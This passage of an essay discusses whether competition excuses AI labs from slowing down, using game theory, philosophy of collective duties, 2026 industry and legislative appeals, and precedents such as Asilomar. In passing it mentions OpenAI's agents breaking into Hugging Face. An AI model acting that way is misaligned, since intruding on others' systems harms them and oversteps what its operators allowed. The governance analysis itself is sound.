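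Coxon and the colleagues who answered him largely agreed about the danger, but he left and they stayed. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and titled his article about them *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title is unfair to people who are trying to prevent those deaths, but he has a serious point. Somebody who believes that her company's product has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone can't plead ignorance. If the risk is unjustified and her work adds to it, she is reckless, however honest she has been. To avoid that charge, Hubinger and Marks need their work to lower the risk by more than their skill and reputation help the company raise it. They may well be right that it does, but they must answer for that judgement themselves.

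Coxon still has to answer for his three years of pretraining work. Resigning ended his contribution but didn't undo that work, and he continued to benefit from some of it. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before he would have become entitled to any shares, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. In a talk at Stanford University in November, he called these "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. People ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

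His departure probably didn't delay any model by a day, since a lab can replace a pretraining researcher's labour fairly easily. It is harder for the public to replace what he can tell them. Lichtenberg reports that his announcement drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar statement by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Within roughly 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

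Other researchers should not count on the same effect. Lichtenberg warns that the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was more credible than those who left before him, and suggests that the timing was right because the public had turned against data centres that year. Leike was more senior and had said much the same thing, but his post drew far fewer views. In an opinion article in the *Indian Express*, Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going wrong inside AI companies. Coxon told AFP in November that only political action would slow the companies down.

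He and Marks both said Anthropic continues because less responsible companies would otherwise build the technology first. This is the "someone else would do it" excuse again, now applied to a company, which has far fewer possible replacements than a pretraining researcher and much more power over what other companies do.

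## Whether competition excuses a company that does not slow down

A company that says its rivals would build the technology anyway is predicting that if it slowed down, the others would carry on and one of them would take the lead. It is also judging that this would be worse than keeping the lead itself, because the new leader would be less careful.

Some companies may race because a lab that falls behind loses customers, investors and staff. But financial pressure doesn't justify racing, just as a haulage firm can't justify sending out lorries with worn brakes by pointing out that its competitors save money the same way. A lab has a more respectable excuse if it races to keep a less careful competitor from taking the lead. However, every lab can offer that excuse, and at most one can be right that it is the most careful. A lab that races also puts pressure on the others, which gives them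 the same excuse.

### Ambitious labs and wary labs

Suppose two labs each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to pace their work. Pacing means holding back more capable models until safety research has caught up. Each cell in the tables below lists Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| Ambitious labs | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
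| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two ambitious labs, A and B, would each most like to race while the other holds back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

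| Wary labs | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A wary lab most wants both labs to pace, perhaps because its leaders think an uncontrolled race could end badly for them too. If B paces, A does better by pacing (4 against 3), and if B races, A does better by racing (2 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who lose a stag when one of them runs off after a hare. If p is the probability that B will pace, A's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so pacing is better when p is above one half.

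Pacing is harder to justify this way when there are more rivals. If A has four rivals and any one of them would spoil the result by racing, the chance that all four will pace must be better than even. If they decide independently and are equally likely to pace, each must be more than about 84 per cent likely to do so.

Both kinds of lab can say that they race because their rivals will. For an ambitious lab this isn't true, since it would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. A wary lab is giving its real reason, but that reason depends on its estimate of how likely its rival is to slow down, which it can check and change. It can ask its rival, offer to let somebody inspect its work, or announce what it would do if the rival agreed to slow down. A wary lab that puts the chance at 40 per cent and has never tried to find out more has a poor excuse, because one credible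 assurance might reverse its decision.

The two kinds of lab also need different remedies. An ambitious lab will pace only if something changes its payoff from racing, such as a penalty of more than one point. Wary labs may need no penalty if they can get good information about each other, but an ambitious lab has a strong reason to pass itself off as wary. Both tables show only the labs' payoffs, although the public would bear much of the danger, so the fact that racing benefits a lab cannot by itself make racing permissible.

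### The duty to collectivise

No single lab can slow the whole field, and the field has no way of deciding to slow itself. It may seem to follow that nobody has a duty to slow it. The philosopher Stephanie Collins described this kind of problem, and proposed a solution, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Only a moral agent can have a duty to act.
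2. A group is a moral agent only if it has enough structure to decide and act as a group.
3. An agent can have a duty only to do something that it is able to do.
4. Sometimes only an organised group could do what is morally needed, and no such group exists.
5. In that case, nobody yet has a duty to do it.
6. But individual agents may be able to take steps towards forming a group that could do it.
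7. So, in suitable circumstances, each of them has a duty to take those steps, and the group will have a duty to act once it exists.

Collins counts an organised group as an agent, so the "individuals" who have this duty to collectivise can be companies as well as people. A lab has no duty to slow the field by itself, because it can't, but it may still have a duty to help create an arrangement that could.

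Spruit, Hoople and Rolfe (2015), in *Just a Cog in the Machine?*, list the conditions under which Collins thinks the duty arises. The outcome must be morally pressing, and either nobody already has a duty to bring it about or too many of those who do are neglecting it. It must also be true that if the individuals took steps towards forming a capable group, that group would have a duty to act. Each must be able to take such steps without unreasonable personal or moral sacrifice. Finally, other people must not be about to form a group with a stronger duty to do the same thing. Once the new group exists and has assigned roles, each member must perform her own.

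A lab can meet the condition about cost more easily than it looks. Slowing down alone might be ruinous, but Collins asks only for steps towards forming a group, such as calling a meeting or drafting an agreement, which are a much smaller burden. It is less clear that the condition about other groups is met. Governments could slow the field by law or treaty, with more authority than the companies have, and if they were about to do so, the labs could reasonably wait. The five state legislators doubted that governments would act quickly enough.

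The argument is also limited to the speed of the whole field, which no single lab controls. It does not excuse a lab for going ahead with a training run it cannot safely contain, because the lab can cancel that run without anyone else's help.

### Where the AI industry fits

Collins's 2019 book *Group Duties* divides all groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. Gendreau (2020) explains the differences in a review of the book, also titled *Group Duties*, and the table uses her examples except in the last column.

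| Type of group | Shared goal | Shared way of deciding | Example | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | No | No | People walking down a street | Everyone who works in the field |
| Coalition | Yes | No | Everyone who wants to cut greenhouse gases | Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Collective | Yes | Yes | A state, or friends planning an outing | A single frontier developer |

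Collins holds that only collectives have duties as groups. When people say that a combination or coalition has a duty, she takes them to be speaking loosely about its members' duties. These members have what she calls coordination duties, which require them to respond to one another with a view to producing the outcome or forming a collective that can. This is slightly more flexible than her earlier view, because people who can coordinate well enough without a formal body no longer have to create one.

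Because the racing companies have no common goal, they are at best a combination. They would become a coalition if they all wanted to moderate the field's pace and knew this about each other. To become a collective, they would also need a joint procedure. Collins gives three conditions for this in her reply to critics, also titled *Group Duties*. Each member must be committed to abide by the procedure, have some input into it, and be able to act on the group's behalf to carry out the result. If the heads of the labs agreed at a summit that safety matters, that would not meet any of these conditions.

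Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that so much can depend on the type of group. When a friend fell from her horse on a ride, Schwenkenbecher went to her while another rider held the horses. On Collins's scheme, she argues, the two helpers might be a coalition if they only exchanged glances, but a collective with a duty of its own once one gave the other an instruction. It would be odd if a few words made such a moral difference. Schwenkenbecher thinks people's obligations depend mainly on what they know about the problem and about each other's beliefs.

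Collins answers that talking isn't enough to make a group a collective, since its members must also meet her three conditions. She adds that in large cases such as climate change, where many people live comfortably despite a well-known moral goal, each person should presume that the others will go on doing so, and should look for the best course given that. A lab could use this presumption as an excuse by assuming that its rivals will race. But Schwenkenbecher would allow the presumption only if the lab had reason to think that its rivals were not changing their minds. In 2026, senior people at several rival labs publicly asked for ways to slow the field, so a lab can no longer just assume that its rivals are set on racing.

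### Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson denies that a group needs a way of deciding in order to have a duty. In one of his cases, a swimmer is in danger and a stranger on the beach starts wading towards her. Others follow, each coordinating with the people next to him, until they have formed a human chain and brought her in. They never committed themselves to a procedure, yet the group seems to have done what it ought to do, and for the right reasons. Collins replies that only individuals made decisions on the beach. On her view, a decision must be made by something with beliefs and intentions, and it governs what that thing does afterwards. She thinks the strangers as a group have no such beliefs or intentions.

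Another of Björnsson's cases is closer to the race between labs. A small ferry would capsize if many of its passengers moved to one side together. They plausibly have a duty not to do this, and they fulfil it by sitting quietly after a hard day's work. Slowing down is also partly a matter of not doing something, and two labs can hold off on training runs without a committee. But the passengers have no wish to move, whereas a lab may gain a great deal by being the only one to start a run. So even if Björnsson is right that people can owe each other restraint without being organised, labs may need some organisation to sustain it.

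Björnsson proposes that a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and its members would ensure it, in a normal way, by caring as much as morality can demand of them. For him, caring includes noticing what affects the thing one cares about and spending effort on it. This standard is demanding for a wary lab, because its leaders can't claim to care about a joint slowdown if they have never looked into whether their rivals would join one.

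Olle Blomberg also objects to Collins, appealing to we-reasoning. Suppose two people must each choose high or low without talking. They do very well if both choose high, fairly well if both choose low, and badly if they choose differently. If one of them asks only what she should do given what the other will do, she gets no answer, because the other is asking the same question about her. If she asks instead what they should do together, she can see that both should choose high, and then she does her part. Blomberg thinks that people who can reason this way can have a duty together, even if they have no procedure for making decisions.

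Collins thinks individual duties are enough to explain such cases. Each person can assume that the other also knows which combination is best and will do her part. Collins also points out that she could work out what her dog ought to do, from the dog's point of view, without giving the dog a duty.

Whichever of them is right, wary labs face a danger that the two people in the high-low game do not. In that game, a mismatch is equally bad for both players. But when one wary lab paces and the other races, the lab that paced gets 1, its worst result, while the other gets 3. The head of a lab may know what "we" ought to do and reasonably fear being the only one who does it. Labs can use we-reasoning to choose a goal, but they still need evidence about what the others will do.

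### Doubt is not enough

That leaves the question of what a lab must do while it lacks this evidence. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas (2015) considers Holly Lawford-Smith's proposal that members of a group with an obligation must do their part unless they reasonably believe too many others will not do theirs. The labs' excuse is roughly this exception, and Aas thinks the proposal is both too strict and too lenient.

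Aas asks us to imagine the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. Only they can remove him, and no guard can do it alone. They cannot safely talk to each other, and a failed attempt would have horrible consequences for whoever began it. Each guard thinks his fellows are decent men who might join him, but he can't be sure whether they would. Lawford-Smith's proposal is too strict here, because it would require a guard to strike first unless he had good reason to believe the others would hold back. Aas thinks uncertainty is enough to excuse the guard.

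But suppose that some of the guards would not strike even if the others did. Aas says they are not excused, even though their uncertainty is just as reasonable. A member who doesn't do her part has met her obligation only if she reasonably doubts that the others will act and is also ready to act if she becomes sufficiently sure that they will.

A wary lab can meet both conditions for being excused, but an ambitious lab cannot, because it isn't willing to slow down even when it is sure that its rival will. Even excellent grounds for expecting its rival to race do not excuse it.

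If each of two labs will slow down only after the other has, both can be willing for years without either slowing down. Aas notes Robert Goodin's point that "I will if you will" may be too simple, and that each party may also have to respond to the other's conditional willingness. In practice, a lab must be ready to accept a rival's offer to slow down together, without waiting for the rival to slow down first.

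A lab must also tell others that it is ready to slow down. Aas discusses whether the officers of the German army had an obligation to assassinate Hitler, which would have required far more coordination than Caligula's guards needed. Fear of the secret police made it hard for the officers to tell each other that they were willing. Aas thinks that if part of the obstacle was a code of honour that forbade certain kinds of deception, and the officers could have given it up, they had to be willing to do so. If the obstacles were impossible to overcome, the army could not have acted and so had no obligation. The heads of AI labs also face obstacles, such as trade secrets and competition law, but they can publish a letter saying they are willing without risking their lives.

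In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas goes further than Collins and argues that even an unorganised group can be an agent. He says that being able to act means being able to succeed by trying, and that such a group tries when each member acts on her willingness to do her part. Collins would say that only the members have duties while the group is unorganised. On both views, a lab has to make its willingness to do its part known, so the disagreement matters less than it seems for a lab deciding what to do.

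Björnsson resists this last demand in cases where the others are sure to refuse. In his example, you, Kim and Jo could rescue a swimmer together, but Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, and you don't know this. He finds it implausible that you have a duty to signal that you are willing, since signalling could achieve nothing. Collins answers that you may have no duty to signal if doing so is any burden to you, but that you should if it is no burden, because Kim and Jo will then know that "the failure is theirs alone". A lab has a stronger reason to signal, because if it publicly offers to slow down and a rival refuses, the rival's staff, customers and government also find out.

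### Nanotechnology researchers at Berkeley

Spruit and her co-authors applied the duty to collectivise to nanotechnology, the study and manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Two were doctoral students in engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and the third was a doctoral student in ethics at Delft in the Netherlands. Between 2013 and 2015 they took part in a joint ethics programme and reflected on the engineers' own experience of the field. They did not run an experiment or a survey, and their account of how researchers work comes mostly from one university.

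They found that individual researchers could neither foresee nor control where their work would lead. For example, physicists discovered the effect behind quantum dots, tiny crystals with unusual optical properties, in 1974, but the first commercial product to use them, a television, did not appear until 2013. Nor could the field as a whole control its direction. Berkeley had more than 100 academics working on nanotechnology, spread over ten departments. Two professors who both studied quantum dots held posts in four departments between them and had written only one paper together. The university had an umbrella organisation for nanotechnology, but academics could ignore it.

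Spruit and colleagues therefore rewrote Collins's conditions for nanotechnology. They made responsible innovation the morally pressing aim, meaning that researchers anticipate the effects of their work, listen to the people affected and change course in response. In their version, researchers have a duty to form a body that can pursue this aim if they can organise themselves without unreasonable burden and nobody better placed will do so. Spruit and colleagues mention computing as a precedent, because early software engineers had organised themselves and written codes of practice.

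They did not claim to have settled the matter, and named three difficulties. First, it is unclear whether a danger that nobody can put a probability on is pressing enough to create a duty, though they suggested that a precautionary approach might justify one. Second, it is hard to determine who belongs to the field, because some people used the word "nanotechnology" to attract funding while others who did similar work avoided it. One answer might be to give the duty to those who benefited from the label. Third, nobody could know in advance whether a body of researchers would make the technology safer.

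Membership is easier to establish in frontier AI, since a handful of well-known companies train the largest models. These companies have also benefited more from their field than any nanotechnologist did by using a fashionable term in a grant application. But the Berkeley case involved no comparable race. A researcher who joined a professional body for nanotechnology might lose a few evenings, but she wouldn't lose her place to a colleague who didn't join. So the study supports the claim that scientists without an organisation can have a duty to create one, though it gives little help with the harder case, in which each member does better if the others join and she doesn't.

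### What the appeals of 2026 reveal about readiness

The appeals made in 2026 are easier to judge if we treat them as attempts to carry out the duty to collectivise, because we can then ask how much reason each gives a rival to believe that others would slow down.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government for help with pacing tools. They thought the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society might then need "the option to buy time". They didn't promise to slow down or say when anyone should.

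Who signed the statement matters more than how many people did. The signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. None of the first 20 people listed works for xAI, so the statement may give the other labs less evidence about xAI.

The signatories expressed quite different hopes in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will really be as transformational as electricity, people had better be intentional about how they introduce it. Zhao called for development driven by responsibility and thoughtfulness, without mentioning a slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate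 voluntarily before the government became involved. He signed partly because the statement helps to create common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something and knows that the others know it too.

Schulman's point is the best case for the statement. Two wary labs can fail to coordinate because neither knows that the other is wary, and a public list of senior names makes that mistake less likely. But an ambitious lab's employees could have signed just as easily, since asking a government for tools doesn't require a company to give anything up. The signatories commented in a personal capacity, and most of them have no authority over their employers' plans. The statement is good evidence that many people in the labs want the option to slow down, but it gives little reason to think that any company would use it.

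In his September essay on the commercial race, Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company can bring in evaluators without the others. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

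Admitting outside evaluators is riskier for a lab than signing a letter, particularly if the lab has something to hide. Evaluators could also tell a rival whether the lab was really slowing down, which is information that wary labs lack. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Anthropic's later decision to delay a training stage by at least six weeks is more direct evidence of willingness to slow down, because the company accepted a disadvantage without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But choosing a short delay for itself doesn't establish that it would accept a long one negotiated with others.

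Another difficulty, which Karpf raised, is that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If every company slows down equally, their order stays the same, which suits the leader. A company in fourth place that offered to stop where it was would be giving up more, so its offer would be better evidence that it was ready to slow down.

The legislators from New York, Illinois and California made the most specific request. Bores and colleagues asked the labs to set up a verifiable agreement "immediately", which they called a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. They wanted the labs to work together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. They did not regard the framework as a replacement for legislation. They did not say how slow the pace should be, how to compare progress on safety with progress on capability, or whether the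 framework could begin without every lab.

Legislators cannot show that a company is ready to slow down, but they have publicly invited every lab to say that it is. After that, it is hard for a lab to claim that it had no way to signal its willingness.

The clearest signal would be a written offer that took effect only when the other labs signed it. It would state which rivals had to join, what each would stop doing and for how long, and what evidence of compliance the lab would accept. No company would have to go first, so a wary lab would risk little by signing. An ambitious lab that signed might be bound to do something it did not want to do. The July statement contains no such offer, and the legislators could only ask the labs to negotiate one.

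### Objections to slowing down together

Even if all the labs were ready to agree to slow down, some people would object. They worry that an agreement between the largest companies would protect those companies from competitors. The companies could settle on a pace that suited them, write safety rules that only a rich company can afford to follow, and keep charging high prices for models that no newcomer was allowed to surpass. In the tables, both labs do well when both pace, but the tables don't include the effects on customers either.

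An agreement to slow down could entrench the leading labs, which is a serious objection to letting them draw up the terms in private, but the objection doesn't apply equally to every kind of slowdown. If the limit covers only models more capable than any that exist, smaller companies can carry on until they reach it, and the leaders lose some of their advantage. A company cannot consistently complain that the same agreement would both hand the lead to its rivals and entrench its own position. A fair agreement would restrict how capable new models could be, place no restrictions on prices or customers, and give somebody other than the market leaders a say in where the limit lies.

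Another objection is that such an agreement may be illegal. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument. A lab's lawyers could reasonably worry about a private agreement to hold back better models, and perhaps even about a public offer to do so.

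Competition law may excuse a lab for not signing an agreement immediately, but not for doing nothing, because the lab can ask the competition authorities what they would permit or ask legislators for an exemption. On Aas's account, members of a group who must be ready to act together must also be willing to remove the obstacles to doing so, if they can. The employees who signed the July statement avoided much of the problem by turning to the government instead of making a pact among themselves. A company that cites competition law as its reason for not coordinating, but has never asked anyone to change or clarify that law, is in much the same position as the wary lab that has never asked its rival.

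The most basic objection is that the danger is overstated. If it is, slowing down isn't morally pressing, Collins's conditions aren't met, and the labs need no excuse. A delay would also do harm, for example by postponing medical discoveries. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI methods, argues that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The French magazine *Alliancy* reported his view in September 2026.

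LeCun may be right about that and still be wrong that the labs can safely race. OpenAI's agents did not need human-level intelligence to break into Hugging Face, and criminals who use a model to attack a hospital don't need it either. His argument counts more heavily against a long halt, which would sacrifice a lot if the worst fears were mistaken, than against developing the tools for one, which would sacrifice fairly little even then. It is also of little use to a company that blames its rivals for the race. If the danger is small, the company can say so and carry on, but if it says it would slow down were it not for the competition, it has already accepted that there is a reason to slow down.

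## What turns a moral appeal into a binding obligation

A lab's leaders can sincerely accept that they have a reason to slow down and still carry on as before. In the hypothetical hospital case, everyone at the company may have believed that it ought to test its model against long attacks. But it was nobody's job to ask about missing tests, so the release went ahead just as it would have if the company had no duty to test.

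In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) distinguishes moral responsibility from what he calls institutional responsibility, which comes with a role. Scientists whose discoveries other people could turn into weapons may have a moral responsibility without an institutional one. In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Miller (2018) writes that they have a moral responsibility, "even if not a legal responsibility", to cooperate in averting or reducing the danger. A scientist who ignores this responsibility does wrong, but she may not break any university rule, and her head of department may have no grounds for raising it with her.

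A moral duty can be real even if nobody acknowledges it. But it binds an institution only if people have set up consequences there for neglecting it. For example, neglecting the duty might stop a release or require someone to explain herself to the board.

### Six questions

None of the philosophers discussed so far offers a test for this, but we can make one out of six questions.

1. Does the duty have a named holder?
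2. Is its content definite?
3. Can an outsider check whether the holder has met it?
4. Does a breach cost the holder something?
5. Is the holder unable to cancel the duty alone?
6. Does anyone have standing to demand that the holder meet it?

The more of these questions we can answer with yes, the closer the duty comes to being a binding obligation. Someone may be able to check compliance without having standing to demand an answer, as when a journalist discovers that a lab skipped its tests but the lab owes her no reply. Consequences for a breach also do little to bind someone who can cancel the duty. For example, a company that would be embarrassed to break its own policy can rewrite the policy first.

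It is harder to judge whether an obligation needs definite content to be binding. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as that a developer must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce, but they soon go out of date and may encourage box-ticking. The paper therefore recommends that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and probably move towards rules as knowledge improves. This advice rests partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. A vague duty can therefore still bind a company if somebody else decides whether the company has met it, but it is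 hardly more than an appeal if the company decides for itself.

A duty can pass all six questions and still be morally doubtful, because the questions concern how firmly it binds. Scientists who work on defence against biological weapons may have an institutional responsibility to learn about germs that resist vaccines, and this may conflict with their moral responsibility not to give others the means to do great harm. Miller (2013) mentions this conflict in *Moral Responsibility, Collective-Action Problems and the Dual-Use Dilemma in Science and Technology* but does not suggest that the stricter duty should take priority.

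### Giving definite duties to roles

Miller's main proposal is that people who are jointly responsible for something should meet that responsibility by designing institutions in which each role carries a definite part of it. In an example from his 2025 paper on weapons, a soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew sends an aircraft, analysts study close-up pictures, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. They are jointly responsible for the killing, but their duties differ. The analysts must judge the target independently of the commander, and the operator must not fire if firing would be unlawful. If the crew kills an innocent man, an investigator can ask which of these duties somebody neglected.

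Miller adds that the designers of such roles partly put existing duties into practice and partly create new ones. Suppose more aircraft might attack a warship than its gunners could handle. An automatic weapon could cope, but it might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. If the navy plans for this and makes certain commanders responsible for using the weapon in such an attack, those commanders acquire a new moral responsibility. The same would happen in the hospital case if the lab gave one person the job of asking about missing tests. Her colleagues would start to rely on her, and she would wrong them, as well as the public, by not asking.

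Miller and Bossomaier (2024), in *Cybersecurity, Ethics, Collective Responsibility*, extend the idea to what they call chains of institutional responsibility, in which the end of one stage triggers the next. After an arrest, for example, the police must charge the suspect or release him within a fixed time. The hospital case had no such trigger. The evaluator's warning would have had some effect if a rule had sent the incomplete report to a named person, who then had to order the missing test or give written reasons for going without it.

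Miller thinks it would be naive to trust scientists entirely to design all this themselves, because thousands of them have worked in programmes to build biological and other weapons of mass destruction. He adds that competition for profit in companies, and for status and grants in universities, can skew decisions about dangerous experiments. He therefore considers outside measures, including compulsory security for samples of dangerous germs and licences for laboratories and DNA-making machines. He finds it much harder to say who should decide whether a dangerous result may be published.

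Governments compete too, which is a problem for this proposal. Miller concedes that we cannot necessarily rely on them to regulate their own countries' research adequately, since each has economic and military reasons to stay ahead. His account of what people should set up is good, but those best able to set it up have reasons not to. In practice, they often start with a weaker arrangement that burdens them less.

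### From an open letter to a treaty

The table puts seven instruments in roughly rising order of bindingness and gives the usual answers to the six questions.

| Instrument | Named holder | Definite content | Outside check | Cost of breach | Holder cannot cancel alone | Standing to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Criticism | No | Nobody |
| Published company policy | The company | Sometimes | If the company allows it | Reputation | No | Rarely anyone |
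| Charter or board rule | Managers, directors | Usually | Rarely | Dismissal | Partly | Directors, some shareholders |
| Contract or funding condition | The party that promised | Usually | By the other party | Money | Yes, while it lasts | The other party |
| Audited industry standard | Each member | Yes | By an auditor | Loss of the certificate | Members can leave | The standards body |
| Statute | Everyone it covers | Varies | By a regulator | Fines, closure | Yes | The regulator, sometimes victims |
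| Treaty | States | Varies | If it provides for inspection | Pressure from other states | States can usually withdraw | Other states |

Suppose 200 engineers sign an open letter asking developers to test every new model against long attacks before release. The request is clear, but no developer has promised anything until a company publishes a policy committing to run the tests. Outsiders can then quote the policy to the company, and a nervous employee can cite it in a meeting. But the managers who wrote the policy can still change it the night before a release.

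The board can make the tests binding on managers by writing them into the company's charter or the board's own rules. How much this adds depends on who controls the votes. Miller and Bossomaier think a corporate voting system is largely pointless if one person can always decide the result, and they mention that Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta. In such a company, a board rule may restrain the managers but will hardly restrain the controlling shareholder.

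When a company promises an outsider that it will run safety tests, and she gives something in exchange, she gains a right to hold the company to that promise. An investor could withhold the next payment, or a hospital could refuse to buy the model, until an independent tester confirms that the company has run the tests. Both have a reason to check. But the investor can also waive the requirement, and the patients whom an attack would harm usually have no agreement with the company.

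If many customers and insurers want the same clause, writing it once is cheaper. A standards body can define a long attack and send auditors to every company that claims to meet the standard. This spreads the duty more widely than separate contracts would, but the duty may be easier to escape. A company can do without the certificate unless its customers insist on one, and an auditor paid by the company may be slow to fail it.

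A legislature can then write the standard into a statute, which also covers companies that never agreed to it. A company cannot repeal the statute, though it can lobby the legislature to do so. Governments that fear losing business to countries without such a law can agree by treaty to pass similar statutes.

A treaty can reach furthest, but it can also bind very loosely. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development of biological weapons since 1975, yet the Soviet Union, which was a member, ran a large weapons programme until 1992. The convention had no system of inspection, and although other members could complain to the United Nations Security Council, the Soviet Union had a veto there. A treaty also may not affect what happens in a laboratory. Studies in countries including the United Kingdom, the United States, Kenya and Ukraine found that practising life scientists knew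 little about the convention, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. A grant condition enforced by inspection may bind a researcher more tightly than a treaty does.

### Whether a culture of responsibility can be legislated

Life scientists have argued for years about whether binding rules are the right way to influence researchers. *Responsibilities or Requirements* (Husbands, 2014) describes two approaches to the misuse of biology. Diplomats and security officials tend to begin with requirements, meaning what scientists must do under treaties and laws. Others begin with responsibilities, meaning what scientists should do as members of their profession. In 2006, for example, Jan van Aken called for legally binding biosecurity measures. By contrast, four officials of Canada's public health agency wrote in *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a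 Canadian Public Health Perspective* (Jacobsen, Mattison et al., 2014) that a culture of responsibility "cannot be legislated, but it can be cultivated".

Lawmakers can hardly write a rule about a danger that nobody has thought about, and researchers are the people most likely to think of it. Influenza research provides an example. In 2006 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, recommended work on how influenza spreads. The scientific community could have discussed then what to do if somebody made a deadly bird flu spread between mammals, but it did not. A heated international debate began only after two teams succeeded in 2011.

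Yet Jacobsen and colleagues wrote the same article to explain a set of proposed regulations. These would require a Canadian laboratory that handles dangerous germs to get a licence, appoint a biological safety officer with access to all the records the officer needs, notify the agency of experiments that make a germ more dangerous, and report accidents that might put the public at risk. The rules would not compel researchers to care, but a researcher who does care and notices something alarming would know to tell the safety officer, who would have duties of her own.

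Husbands holds that the two approaches are compatible, since many laws grow out of social norms, and that the main question is where to begin. I think she is right about scientists who are willing to listen. Appeals to professional responsibility have less effect on those who aren't, and the scientists who joined weapons programmes presumably had professional norms too. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones asks who can notice a risk and what those people are able or willing to do about it. A good culture makes people more willing to act, but a junior researcher may still need a rule that obliges her superiors to respond.

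### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about making bacteria that could spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. Several signatories were leaders in the technique, so the request covered their own research. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to assess the dangers and draw up guidelines.

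In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They concluded that most recombinant DNA work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. In June 1976, less than two years after the appeal, the NIH turned these conclusions into guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. Researchers who wanted NIH funding had to comply, and their institutions had to set up committees to review the precautions.

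Researchers who did not get the required approvals could lose federal grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without the approvals he needed, and he lost federal grants as a result.

The guidelines did not bind private companies, because the NIH had no grants to withdraw from them. Genentech, founded the same year the guidelines were issued, set out to make medicines with the new technique. Companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, and several said they did. Congress considered bills to cover industry in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The guidelines did not bind laboratories abroad either, although Britain and other countries made their own arrangements. The Soviet weapons programme was also not covered, and it continued in secret while Soviet biologists attended the conference.

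Asilomar's organisers also kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on accidents and leaving biological weapons aside. Most of those who decided how much risk was acceptable were scientists who wanted to do the experiments. The NIH then both funded and policed the research, and when no harm appeared, it relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards. That may well have been reasonable, but the people in control had a stake in the result.

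### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

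| Question | Recombinant DNA under the 1976 guidelines | The 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | Grant-holders and their institutions | "All AI labs", none of which had agreed |
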